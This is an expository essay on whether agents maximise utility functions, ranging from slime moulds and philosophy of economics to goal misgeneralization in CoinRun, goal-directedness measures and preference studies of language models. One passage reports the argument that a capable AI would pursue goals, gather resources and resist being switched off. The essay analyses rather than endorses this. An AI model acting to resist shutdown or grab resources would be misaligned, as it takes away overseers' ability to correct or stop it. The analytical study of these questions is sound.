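An organism without neurons can still make choices that form a neat ranking. *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, is a single large cell that creeps over surfaces in search of food. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) let it choose between foods that varied in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Slime moulds avoid light, so a rich food in a bright place involves a trade-off.

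The slime mould's preferences were transitive when it chose between two foods at a time. But its preference between the first two foods changed when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior one. Assigning each food a fixed value could not account for this, so the slime mould was probably comparing the foods with one another instead of evaluating each separately.

A researcher who had seen only the pairwise choices could have fitted a utility function to them and expected it to predict choices among three foods. Menu-invariant cells would explain why a monkey's choices are transitive, but transitive choices are no evidence that an animal has such cells.

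### What the cells would tell us about preferences

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this matters to economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that it doesn't. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide their position into three claims: that only people's choices count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that an economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

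On this view, economists can go on using utility functions whether or not anyone finds value cells. Gul and Pesendorfer are right that recordings can't refute a theory that is only about choices. Their weakest claim is that only choices count as evidence. The two accounts of what sets a taxi driver's target imply different choices after a fare rise, so they are different theories even by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard. But an economist advising the city before the rise would have to ignore what drivers said about their targets, however much it improved the forecast.

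Some philosophers defend the related view that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. One common objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *Preferences*, Guala imagines Tony, who goes to the pizzeria he likes less because he thinks his favourite is closed, and Vincent, who goes to the same place because he likes it best. They make the same choice that evening but have different preferences. The other objection is that a preference can't cause choices if it is just a pattern in them.

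Kate Vredenburgh answers the second objection by arguing that a pattern can explain a choice without causing it, because the pattern shows that the choice belongs with many others. Johanna Thoma defends the view on practical grounds, since it keeps economists out of psychologists' disputes and lets them apply one theory to agents that decide in very different ways. These are real advantages, but economists could have them without identifying preferences with choices. They could define a preference as whatever state plays a certain part in producing choices, and leave others to find out what that state is.

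Dietrich and List take roughly this approach. They hold that preferences are real mental states, which we infer from behaviour as physicists infer electrons from what they can observe. But they also distinguish the mind from the brain, and reject attempts to replace preferences with descriptions of neurons. If value cells exist, they help show how a monkey's brain produces its preferences. If they don't, the preferences may still be real but depend on activity spread across many regions.

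The comparison with electrons is also the most vulnerable part of Dietrich and List's case. Physicists get the same answer when they measure an electron's charge by different methods. But Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences could depend on how researchers elicited them, and suggested that people construct a preference when someone asks for it. Hayden and Niv use this finding to argue against a stored scale of values. Dietrich and List can reply that a mental state may be real even if it is short-lived. But if the value cells did not exist and different ways of measuring preferences kept giving different results, it would be hard to say what evidence could show that a preference was not there.

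Guala rejects both positions and regards preferences as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Two glasses may be fragile for different physical reasons, and two agents may likewise have the same preference for different reasons. Committees can have preferences too. Suppose the three members of a committee rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote, the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although each member's ranking is transitive. A single person might have the same circular preferences because she compares the plans on a different feature each time.

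If value cells exist, they are the basis of some preferences in some animals, and a slime mould's preferences have another basis. If they don't, monkeys' preferences have some other basis that we haven't found. Treating preferences as dispositions fits the variety of choosers better than the other views do, but it predicts very little. Knowing that a monkey is disposed to choose grape juice doesn't tell us how an electric current in its brain will affect its choices, just as knowing that a glass is fragile doesn't tell us whether it will survive hot water. To predict such effects, we need to know the basis of the disposition, which Guala leaves to psychology and other sciences.

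Moscati, who considers even the checklist for gambles an as-if model, calls his position "as-if mentalism". He thinks economists should keep talking about preferences and utilities because they help explain choices, but needn't believe that these concepts refer to anything in the mind. His position doesn't require value cells, and their existence might even be a problem for it, though he could point out that a monkey comparing two amounts of juice isn't multiplying utilities by probabilities.

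Moscati's position is hardest to maintain when a model correctly predicts the effect of interfering with the process it describes. Ballesta and his colleagues assumed that certain cells encode the value of each offer, and used this to predict which way a current would push a monkey's choices. If the values were only a useful fiction, it would be surprising that increasing them with an electrode had the predicted effect. Moscati could accept that these values are real and still doubt that anything similar happens when someone chooses a pension.

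## A twitching robot and a coin-collecting game program: one behaviour, many utility functions

Neuroscientists have to infer what the cells in the monkey's brain encode, but people design artificial agents and can put one through the same situation a thousand times, then change a single detail and start again. This makes it easier to see how little it can mean to say that an agent maximises a utility function.

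### A utility function for twitching

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose that each second the robot can either twitch or stay still, and that it always twitches. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action the robot could take next, we can define

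U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot does after h, and 0 otherwise

Over ten seconds the robot collects 10 units of utility, and any other behaviour would collect at most 9. We could instead assign 1 to every history in which the robot does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. Either way, the robot is a perfect maximiser. We can build a function in the same way for a robot that never moves, or for one that looks up each move in a table of random numbers, and that robot is then a perfect maximiser too. This is the same trick as writing the whole menu into the description of each of Ruth's apples, but applied to everything a machine ever does. We therefore can't predict anything about how a machine will behave if we know only that it maximises some utility function.

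Most of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern lotteries. When we know exactly what each action leads to, the theorem requires only a complete and transitive ranking, and we can always rank the history that happened above the ones that didn't. Shah adds that the robot could even be intelligent in a sense, since some part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting the twitching.

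Even when choices between lotteries fit expected utility, they also fit other theories about what the chooser believes and how she uses those beliefs, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000. Suppose Mara values a mango at 1, a pear at 0.7 and an apple at 0, and has to choose between a pear and a ticket with a 0.8 chance of a mango and otherwise an apple. The ticket's expected utility is 0.8, so she takes it. But suppose she doesn't think in probabilities, and instead rates her confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, where an outcome with probability p gets 9p + 1. With the ticket, the mango gets 8.2 and the apple 2.8, while the certain pear gets 10. She subtracts 1 from each rating, multiplies by the utility and adds up the results, which gives 7.2 for the ticket and 6.3 for the pear. Her totals are always nine times the expected utilities, so she always makes the same choices, although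 her ratings don't obey the laws of probability.

The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that we therefore can't use representation theorems to determine someone's degrees of belief and utilities. They also denied that the theorems show that people ought to maximise expected utility.

### Does consistency lead to goals?

Shah was responding to an argument about future AI systems. Suppose Mara really did prefer mango to pear, pear to apple and apple to mango, and would pay a cent for each swap. Starting with a mango, she could swap it for an apple, the apple for a pear and the pear for a mango, and end up where she began with three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any such weakness that people could spot.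 Other writers then concluded that a capable AI system would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

Shah objects to the last step. The twitching robot maximises expected utility and nobody can pump money out of it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. A capable system may well have goals because people are likely to build it that way, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

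Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first step, the claim that an agent can be exploited unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. According to Thornley, none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. "Dutch book" results, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

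An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from a series of trades that would leave it worse off. Ruth couldn't compare the job in Oslo with the one in Lyon, and an extra €10 a month wouldn't have changed that. If she starts with the Oslo job, she might swap it for Lyon, then swap Lyon for the Oslo job at €10 a month less, and so lose €10 a month for nothing. Thornley's solution is never to take an option worse than one she has already turned down. Since she doesn't prefer the worse-paid Oslo job to Lyon, refusing it doesn't go against her preferences.

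The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His argument assumes that Ruth's choice should depend only on the options still open to her, not on what she turned down before. That may be right about rationality, but an engineer can build a machine that remembers what it has turned down. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

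Shah can find a utility function for any machine because the function only has to fit what the machine does. This is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents can't have one, because Thornley requires the function to fit the agent's preferences, including its lack of a preference between some options.

Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices. But suppose the program made them because it preferred both a better membership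 and saving money, and weighed the two differently each time. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its designers have a reason to correct this, and a rival program without the flaw has an advantage.

Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that will trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. It will also get what it wants more effectively, because it has stopped working against itself. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

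Grace's argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot if the robot has nothing like preferences. So Grace may be right that consistency sharpens goals an agent already has, and Shah may be right that it can't create them. Grace's argument also requires preferences to be more than patterns in behaviour, and she admits that it isn't clear what they would be. Her best suggestion is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is close to what we have called an internalised goal.

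### Limiting which functions count

We can try to make "maximises a utility function" informative by allowing only some functions. For example, we could assign utility only to states of the world at a single moment, not to histories or actions. Suppose the robot's arm twitches up one second and down the next. If "up" has more utility than "down", the robot should raise its arm and keep it there. The twitching fits only a function that gives both positions the same utility, and that function would fit staying still just as well.

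This limit excludes many sensible aims, as Richard Ngo describes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if we assign utility to being in a particular city, but she may simply like round trips if we assign it to whole histories. The first approach also excludes an author's aim of having at least one person read her book in every year of the next thousand, because we can't tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether she has succeeded.

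The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. We can call her inconsistent only if we decide that these differences don't count, which is the judgement Broome had to make about apples. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal consistency to predict behaviour and talk about goals instead, accepting that the idea of a goal is subjective.

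We could also allow only functions with short descriptions. A function that lists a thousand arbitrary moves is about as long as a record of the moves. "Get to the charger" is much shorter, and it predicts a different path from each corner of the room. Shah thinks a machine that contains an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

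But "1 for every twitch" is also short. The limit helps only if we compare the utility function with the shortest description that doesn't mention utility. For the twitching robot, that description is "always twitches", so the utility function adds nothing. For a robot that finds its way to the charger from anywhere, a list of which way to turn at each point would be far longer than a statement of its goal.

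### The coin and the right-hand wall

Even a short function over outcomes may be the wrong one. CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives reward. A program learns the game by reinforcement learning, in which it tries moves and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

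In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The program learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

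The table compares what three utility functions predict with what happened.

| What the function rewards | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin somewhere else | End wall that the character can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reaching the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Passes through the wall |
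| *What the program did* | *Ran to the end* | *Usually ran to the end* | *Passed through all 114 times it got there* |

All three functions would have fit the program's choices in a hold-out test on new levels like those used in training. The researchers could tell the functions apart only by changing something that had never varied in training. Other functions may also fit all three columns, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim to have found the only one.

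They also looked inside the program. Its "actor" chose the moves, and its "critic" estimated future reward. The actor learned from those estimates during training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. When the character could pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

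The critic is the part of the program most like a utility function, but it matched neither the real reward nor the actor's behaviour. It influenced the actor during training but does not affect its moves afterwards. Someone who took the critic's numbers for the trained program's goal would have expected the character to stop at the wall.

The same researchers found similar failures in other games. A program that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the program earned rewards only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, including those it could never use.

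Success rates alone can hide this kind of failure by making a program look moderately interested in coins. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, and it didn't turn back for coins it had run past.

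More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for useful levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the program's own score. A program that only runs right has high regret where the coin is somewhere else, so training that favours high-regret levels gives it more of those. Varied training works only if the designers, or their method, can produce levels where getting the coin and running right require different behaviour, which is easy in this game once someone has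 thought of moving the coin.

Designers can sometimes find the problem without testing on new levels. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains programs whose rules people can read. In one test, the program had to reach a goal square while avoiding lava, and neither moved during training. Its rules solved that layout, but anyone reading them could see that they wouldn't work on others. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the program got stuck. They present this as another case of a wrong goal, but a program that gets stuck, unlike one that skilfully reaches the wrong place, may just have learned a route.

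### When does a system have a goal?

To say that the CoinRun program had the wrong goal, we have to assume that it had a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a relaxed way of deciding whether it did. We can predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, or we can take what he calls the intentional stance and treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Taking the intentional stance makes sense when it helps us predict what the thing will do.

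Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain this with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics is more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case because "switches on the heating when it's cold" and "tries to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network in a strong Go program is at the other extreme, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

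Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid that contained four balloons, and considered two accounts of its path. On one, it was a device that chose each move from its previous move and what was directly in front of it. On the other, it was an agent that was trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. If the two accounts are equally likely to begin with, then

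P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

When the triangle ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as likely on the device account as on the agent account. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times as likely on the agent account. The agent account also made the path more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple device would hardly ever have reached it.

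The test should class the twitching robot as a device, since the robot is much like the triangle running in circles. Langosco and colleagues applied the test to a simple stand-in for the CoinRun program, which always went to where the goal had been during training. They found a 99.99 per cent probability that the stand-in was an agent, but only a 7 per cent probability for a program that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else.

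These verdicts depend on which goals the researchers allow. The only goals they considered for the triangle were the four balloons. If "run in circles" had been on the list, the agent account would have predicted the circles very well. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each description a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, which stops long, arbitrary goals from scoring best. But with short goals such as "twitch", the two accounts may score about the same.

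### Leaving out the agent's own actions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues deal with the twitching function more directly, by choosing which features of the world a goal may refer to. They start with a possible utility function and imagine an agent that tends to choose higher utility but makes random errors. They then set the error rate that best predicts the real agent's choices. The score is how much better these predictions are than random guessing, measured by the average log probability assigned to each real choice.

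A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best imaginary agent does the same, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

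We can do the same for the robot and for a one-move version of CoinRun, in which the program always goes right.

| System and situation | What the utility function rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | Twitching | 0.69 |
| Twitching robot | Anything that twitching doesn't affect | 0 |
| Game program, coin always on the right | The coin | 0.69 |
| Game program, coin always on the right | Being on the right | 0.69 |
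| Game program, coin equally often on each side | The coin | 0 |
| Game program, coin equally often on each side | Being on the right | 0.69 |

The top row shows Shah's point again. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for "wanting" its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving out actions and looking at their effects. The robot then scores zero. The middle rows show that the measure can't distinguish the two goals in CoinRun while the coin stays on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a true goal may be one that keeps predicting behaviour when the situation changes, which is what our transfer test checks.

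The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the score fell for a program that always took the best route, because the goal had become easier to reach by accident. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. They therefore think that looking at what a system actually does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't meet the definition. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

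The twitching robot fails this test, since it would twitch regardless of what the twitching did. A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. The trained CoinRun program would probably fail as well. If someone swapped the effects of the left and right controls, it would presumably keep pressing "right" and run the wrong way, because it stopped learning when its training ended. Kenton and colleagues say that most trained programs of this kind are not agents on their own. The training process is an agent, because training with the swapped controls would have produced a different program.

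So Orseau's test separates the two examples and Kenton's doesn't, because the tests involve different kinds of change. Unlike the robot, the CoinRun program can cope with obstacles it has never seen before, but it can't cope with controls that work differently. Whether that amounts to an internalised goal depends on how many kinds of change we expect an agent with a goal to cope with. A list of the changes the program can cope with is more useful for predicting its behaviour than a yes-or-no answer about whether it has a goal.

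Some researchers doubt that the question of whether a system is an agent has a yes-or-no answer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals. The definition covers thermostats, whether or not they are "really" agents. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that we can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

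Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always split the goal more finely. They also imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole, where every move leads to the same end, so wandering at random looks just like pursuing black holes. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

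That is right about any single score, but some questions about goals still have objective answers. There may be no exact answer to whether the agent wants cheese, but we can move the cheese and see whether the agent follows it or goes to the old spot.

Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the difficulty. Xu (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposes a measure that is easier to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the approach as training a classifier to recognise, from a network's internal activity, whether the network learned from rare or frequent rewards, and counting networks that learned from rare rewards as more goal-directed. The reward in CoinRun is rare, so such a classifier might well classify the program as goal-directed, but that wouldn't show whether its goal was the coin.

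Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a small language model from OpenAI move one square at a time towards a goal on grids with walls, then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes made no significant difference to the model's performance, whereas an agent that had only learned to go right would have done much worse on the reflected grids.

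The researchers could also decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the locations of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Like recording from a monkey's value cells, decoding shows that the information is there. Changing the map could test whether the model uses it.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When there was a door to unlock, nobody could have told from the model's route that keys also attracted it for another reason.

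## Language models asked to choose between outcomes: is there one ranking?

Unlike the CoinRun program, a language model can answer questions, so researchers can ask it which of two outcomes it prefers and fit a utility function to thousands of its answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and concluded that coherent value systems had emerged in the larger ones. Other researchers have since found some order in the tasks models choose. But models also sometimes pick an outcome less often after researchers have improved it, which is hard to reconcile with a single ranking of all outcomes.

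### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for. If a model picked the kayak over a coffee mug in 14 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 70 per cent preference for the kayak.

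An ordinary utility function can't reproduce that 70 per cent, because it implies that the model will always take the option with the higher number. They therefore fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean. In each comparison, both outcomes get a utility drawn from their own bell curves, and the higher one wins. If μ is an outcome's mean utility and σ² its variance, then

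P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak's mean is 1 higher than the mug's and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If each variance were 2, the fraction would be 1/2 and the figure would drop to 69 per cent.

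The fitted numbers can also be used to predict the model's choices between pairs it hasn't been asked about. If the model picks the kayak over the mug 84 per cent of the time and the mug over a pencil 84 per cent of the time, and every variance is 0.5, the kayak's mean must be 2 above the pencil's. The model should then pick the kayak over the pencil about 98 per cent of the time. This saves a lot of work, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs and the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them by default.

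The researchers tested the fit on pairs they had left out. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the function correctly predicted which outcome the model would favour in 92 per cent of these pairs; random guessing would be right in 50 per cent. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that they used as their measure of scale. Those models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences. According to the paper, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular in the largest models, though its figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5 per cent.

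This test uses held-out choices, but beating random answering is easy, since a function that only ranked good news above bad news would predict many of these choices. The lotteries are a stricter test. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the utility of the gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in models with higher exam scores.

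For some of the models, they also trained a simple classifier to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome alone. The classifier did little better than chance on the smallest model, but on larger ones it came close to the accuracy of the fitted function. As with the grid map that Arghal and colleagues decoded, the model may not use this information when it chooses.

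### An exchange rate for lives

The best-known results of the paper are exchange rates. To find out how a model trades one kind of good against another, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. They then worked out what quantities of two goods had the same utility. They report that GPT-4o treats roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, although it may deny ranking nationalities when someone asks it outright.

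Such an exchange rate can be large even if the underlying preference is weak. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. For a difference in *b* of 1.15, the rate is about 10 when *a* is 0.5 and about 100 when *a* is 0.25. So a model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred will produce extreme exchange rates from a slight leaning towards one country. The leaning may still be objectionable, but "ten lives for one" describes the fitted curves better than any comparison the model has made.

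When we compare the rankings of two models, we could mistake a difference in belief for a difference in values, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give the news of a cure a low utility.

### Choosing work and then doing it

When GPT-4o chooses a kayak in a hypothetical question, it doesn't receive one, so the choice has no consequence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, most of them from the website Quora, and then answered the one it chose. In another, it chose between two tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work from 44 occupations, and started on its choice. To save money, the researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), without telling the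 models in advance. A third experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each task a score. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings, it can be written as

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + α)/400))

where d is the first option's score minus the second's, and α is the model's bias towards whichever option comes first. Suppose that a model likes one task 200 points more than another. Without any bias, it picks that task 76 per cent of the time. With a bias of 400 points, it picks the task 97 per cent of the time when it comes first and 24 per cent when it comes second. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, gives about 60 per cent, so it gets the direction right but makes the preference look weaker. Estimating α separately recovers the 76 per cent, provided that the bias is the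 same for every pair.

Some of the biases were very large. Given two equally preferred professional tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to choose the first as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second.

After allowing for this bias, Wang and colleagues found clear preferences. Models liked explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements. They also avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear. Among the professional tasks, they favoured scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. They were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when the outputs were equally long.

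Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure". To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B turn the essays into questions that might have prompted them. Models almost always chose these over questions from real people. The models may prefer reflective topics, but they might also have been responding to something in how the questions were written, since a language model wrote all the leisure questions and none of the others.

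The experiment doesn't establish a single ranking of all 200 questions. The researchers divided them into 20 sets of ten, each with one question from every category, and compared questions only within a set. This gave them 20 short rankings, and putting those on one scale depends on an assumption built into the fitting. The evidence for a ranking of categories is better, because the researchers compared every pair of categories in all 20 sets.

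Wang and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to have fewer circular preferences between questions (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). This agrees with Mazeika's result, but two less interesting explanations are also possible.

Position bias can itself make choices circular. When the researchers left out the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. They reply that circular choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but the trend may then mean only that the order of the options affects more capable models less.

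Strong preferences also produce fewer cycles by themselves. If a model has a perfectly orderly ranking but gives noisy answers, and it answers once about each pair of three questions that are 50 points apart, its answers will be circular about 24 per cent of the time. If the questions are 400 points apart, its answers will be circular less than 2 per cent of the time. Capable models could therefore have fewer cycles because their preferences are stronger, even if they are no more orderly.

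### Making an outcome better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a function can fit a model's choices among a fixed set of outcomes without predicting what the model would choose if one of them changed. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

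Suppose one of these ladders runs from a car that barely starts to a superb one, and one of the other outcomes is a week in Rome. A model with a single ranking should pick the car over Rome at least as often at each step of the ladder as at the step below. If it picks a decent car over Rome, and a good car over a decent one, but Rome over the good car, its preferences are circular.

This works only if the steps are in the right order, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, check the order. They kept 100 of 146 ladders, which gave them 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passed if the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell from one step to the next. The table shows the pass rates for the six models they tested both with reasoning, where the model works through the question before it answers, and without it.

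| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot. Nano, the smallest, did better with it than the full-sized model did without it. But reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. Larger models didn't always do better either, since Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that greater capability doesn't automatically bring coherence.

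### How much of the failure is noise?

The test is strict. If a model picks the car 10 times out of 20 at one step and 9 times at the next, the curve fails. Even if the model's true chance of picking the car rises from 50 to 60 per cent between two steps, the count will fall about one time in five, assuming 20 independent answers at each step. Every curve has six places where the count can fall.

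The answers were probably far from independent, though. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer, and they report that most choices were close to unanimous. Luck therefore explains fewer of the failures than that calculation suggests. They describe two ways to separate luck from real reversals, resampling the answers and counting only statistically significant drops, but don't report results for either.

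Their other measures suggest that most failures are dips in a curve that otherwise rises. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93 per cent of the variation across the seven steps. In 95 per cent of cases, knowing which step an outcome was on significantly improved predictions of choices that the researchers had held back. A test for a rising trend was significant for 77 per cent of curves, but that figure may be too high because the test counts 20 nearly identical answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

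A curve can also fail without contradicting the kind of ranking that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose Rome has a mean utility of 0 and a decent car a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model will pick the decent car over Rome 84 per cent of the time. If a good car has a mean of 1.2 but a variance of 2, the model will pick it over Rome only 78 per cent of the time, because its higher variance outweighs its higher mean. The ranking of means is contradicted only if the model favours the decent car over Rome and Rome over the good car, and the pass rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

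In another respect, the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model would give up any car to prevent a war, it will choose preventing the war at all seven steps, so its choices won't show how it values better cars. This may have helped Opus. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58 per cent.

The failures don't seem to come from missing the difference between the steps. When GPT-5.4 had to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, it picked the better one 99 per cent of the time, even without reasoning. This makes its 41.3 per cent pass rate more striking, although the ladders were all ones that a closely related model had already ordered correctly.

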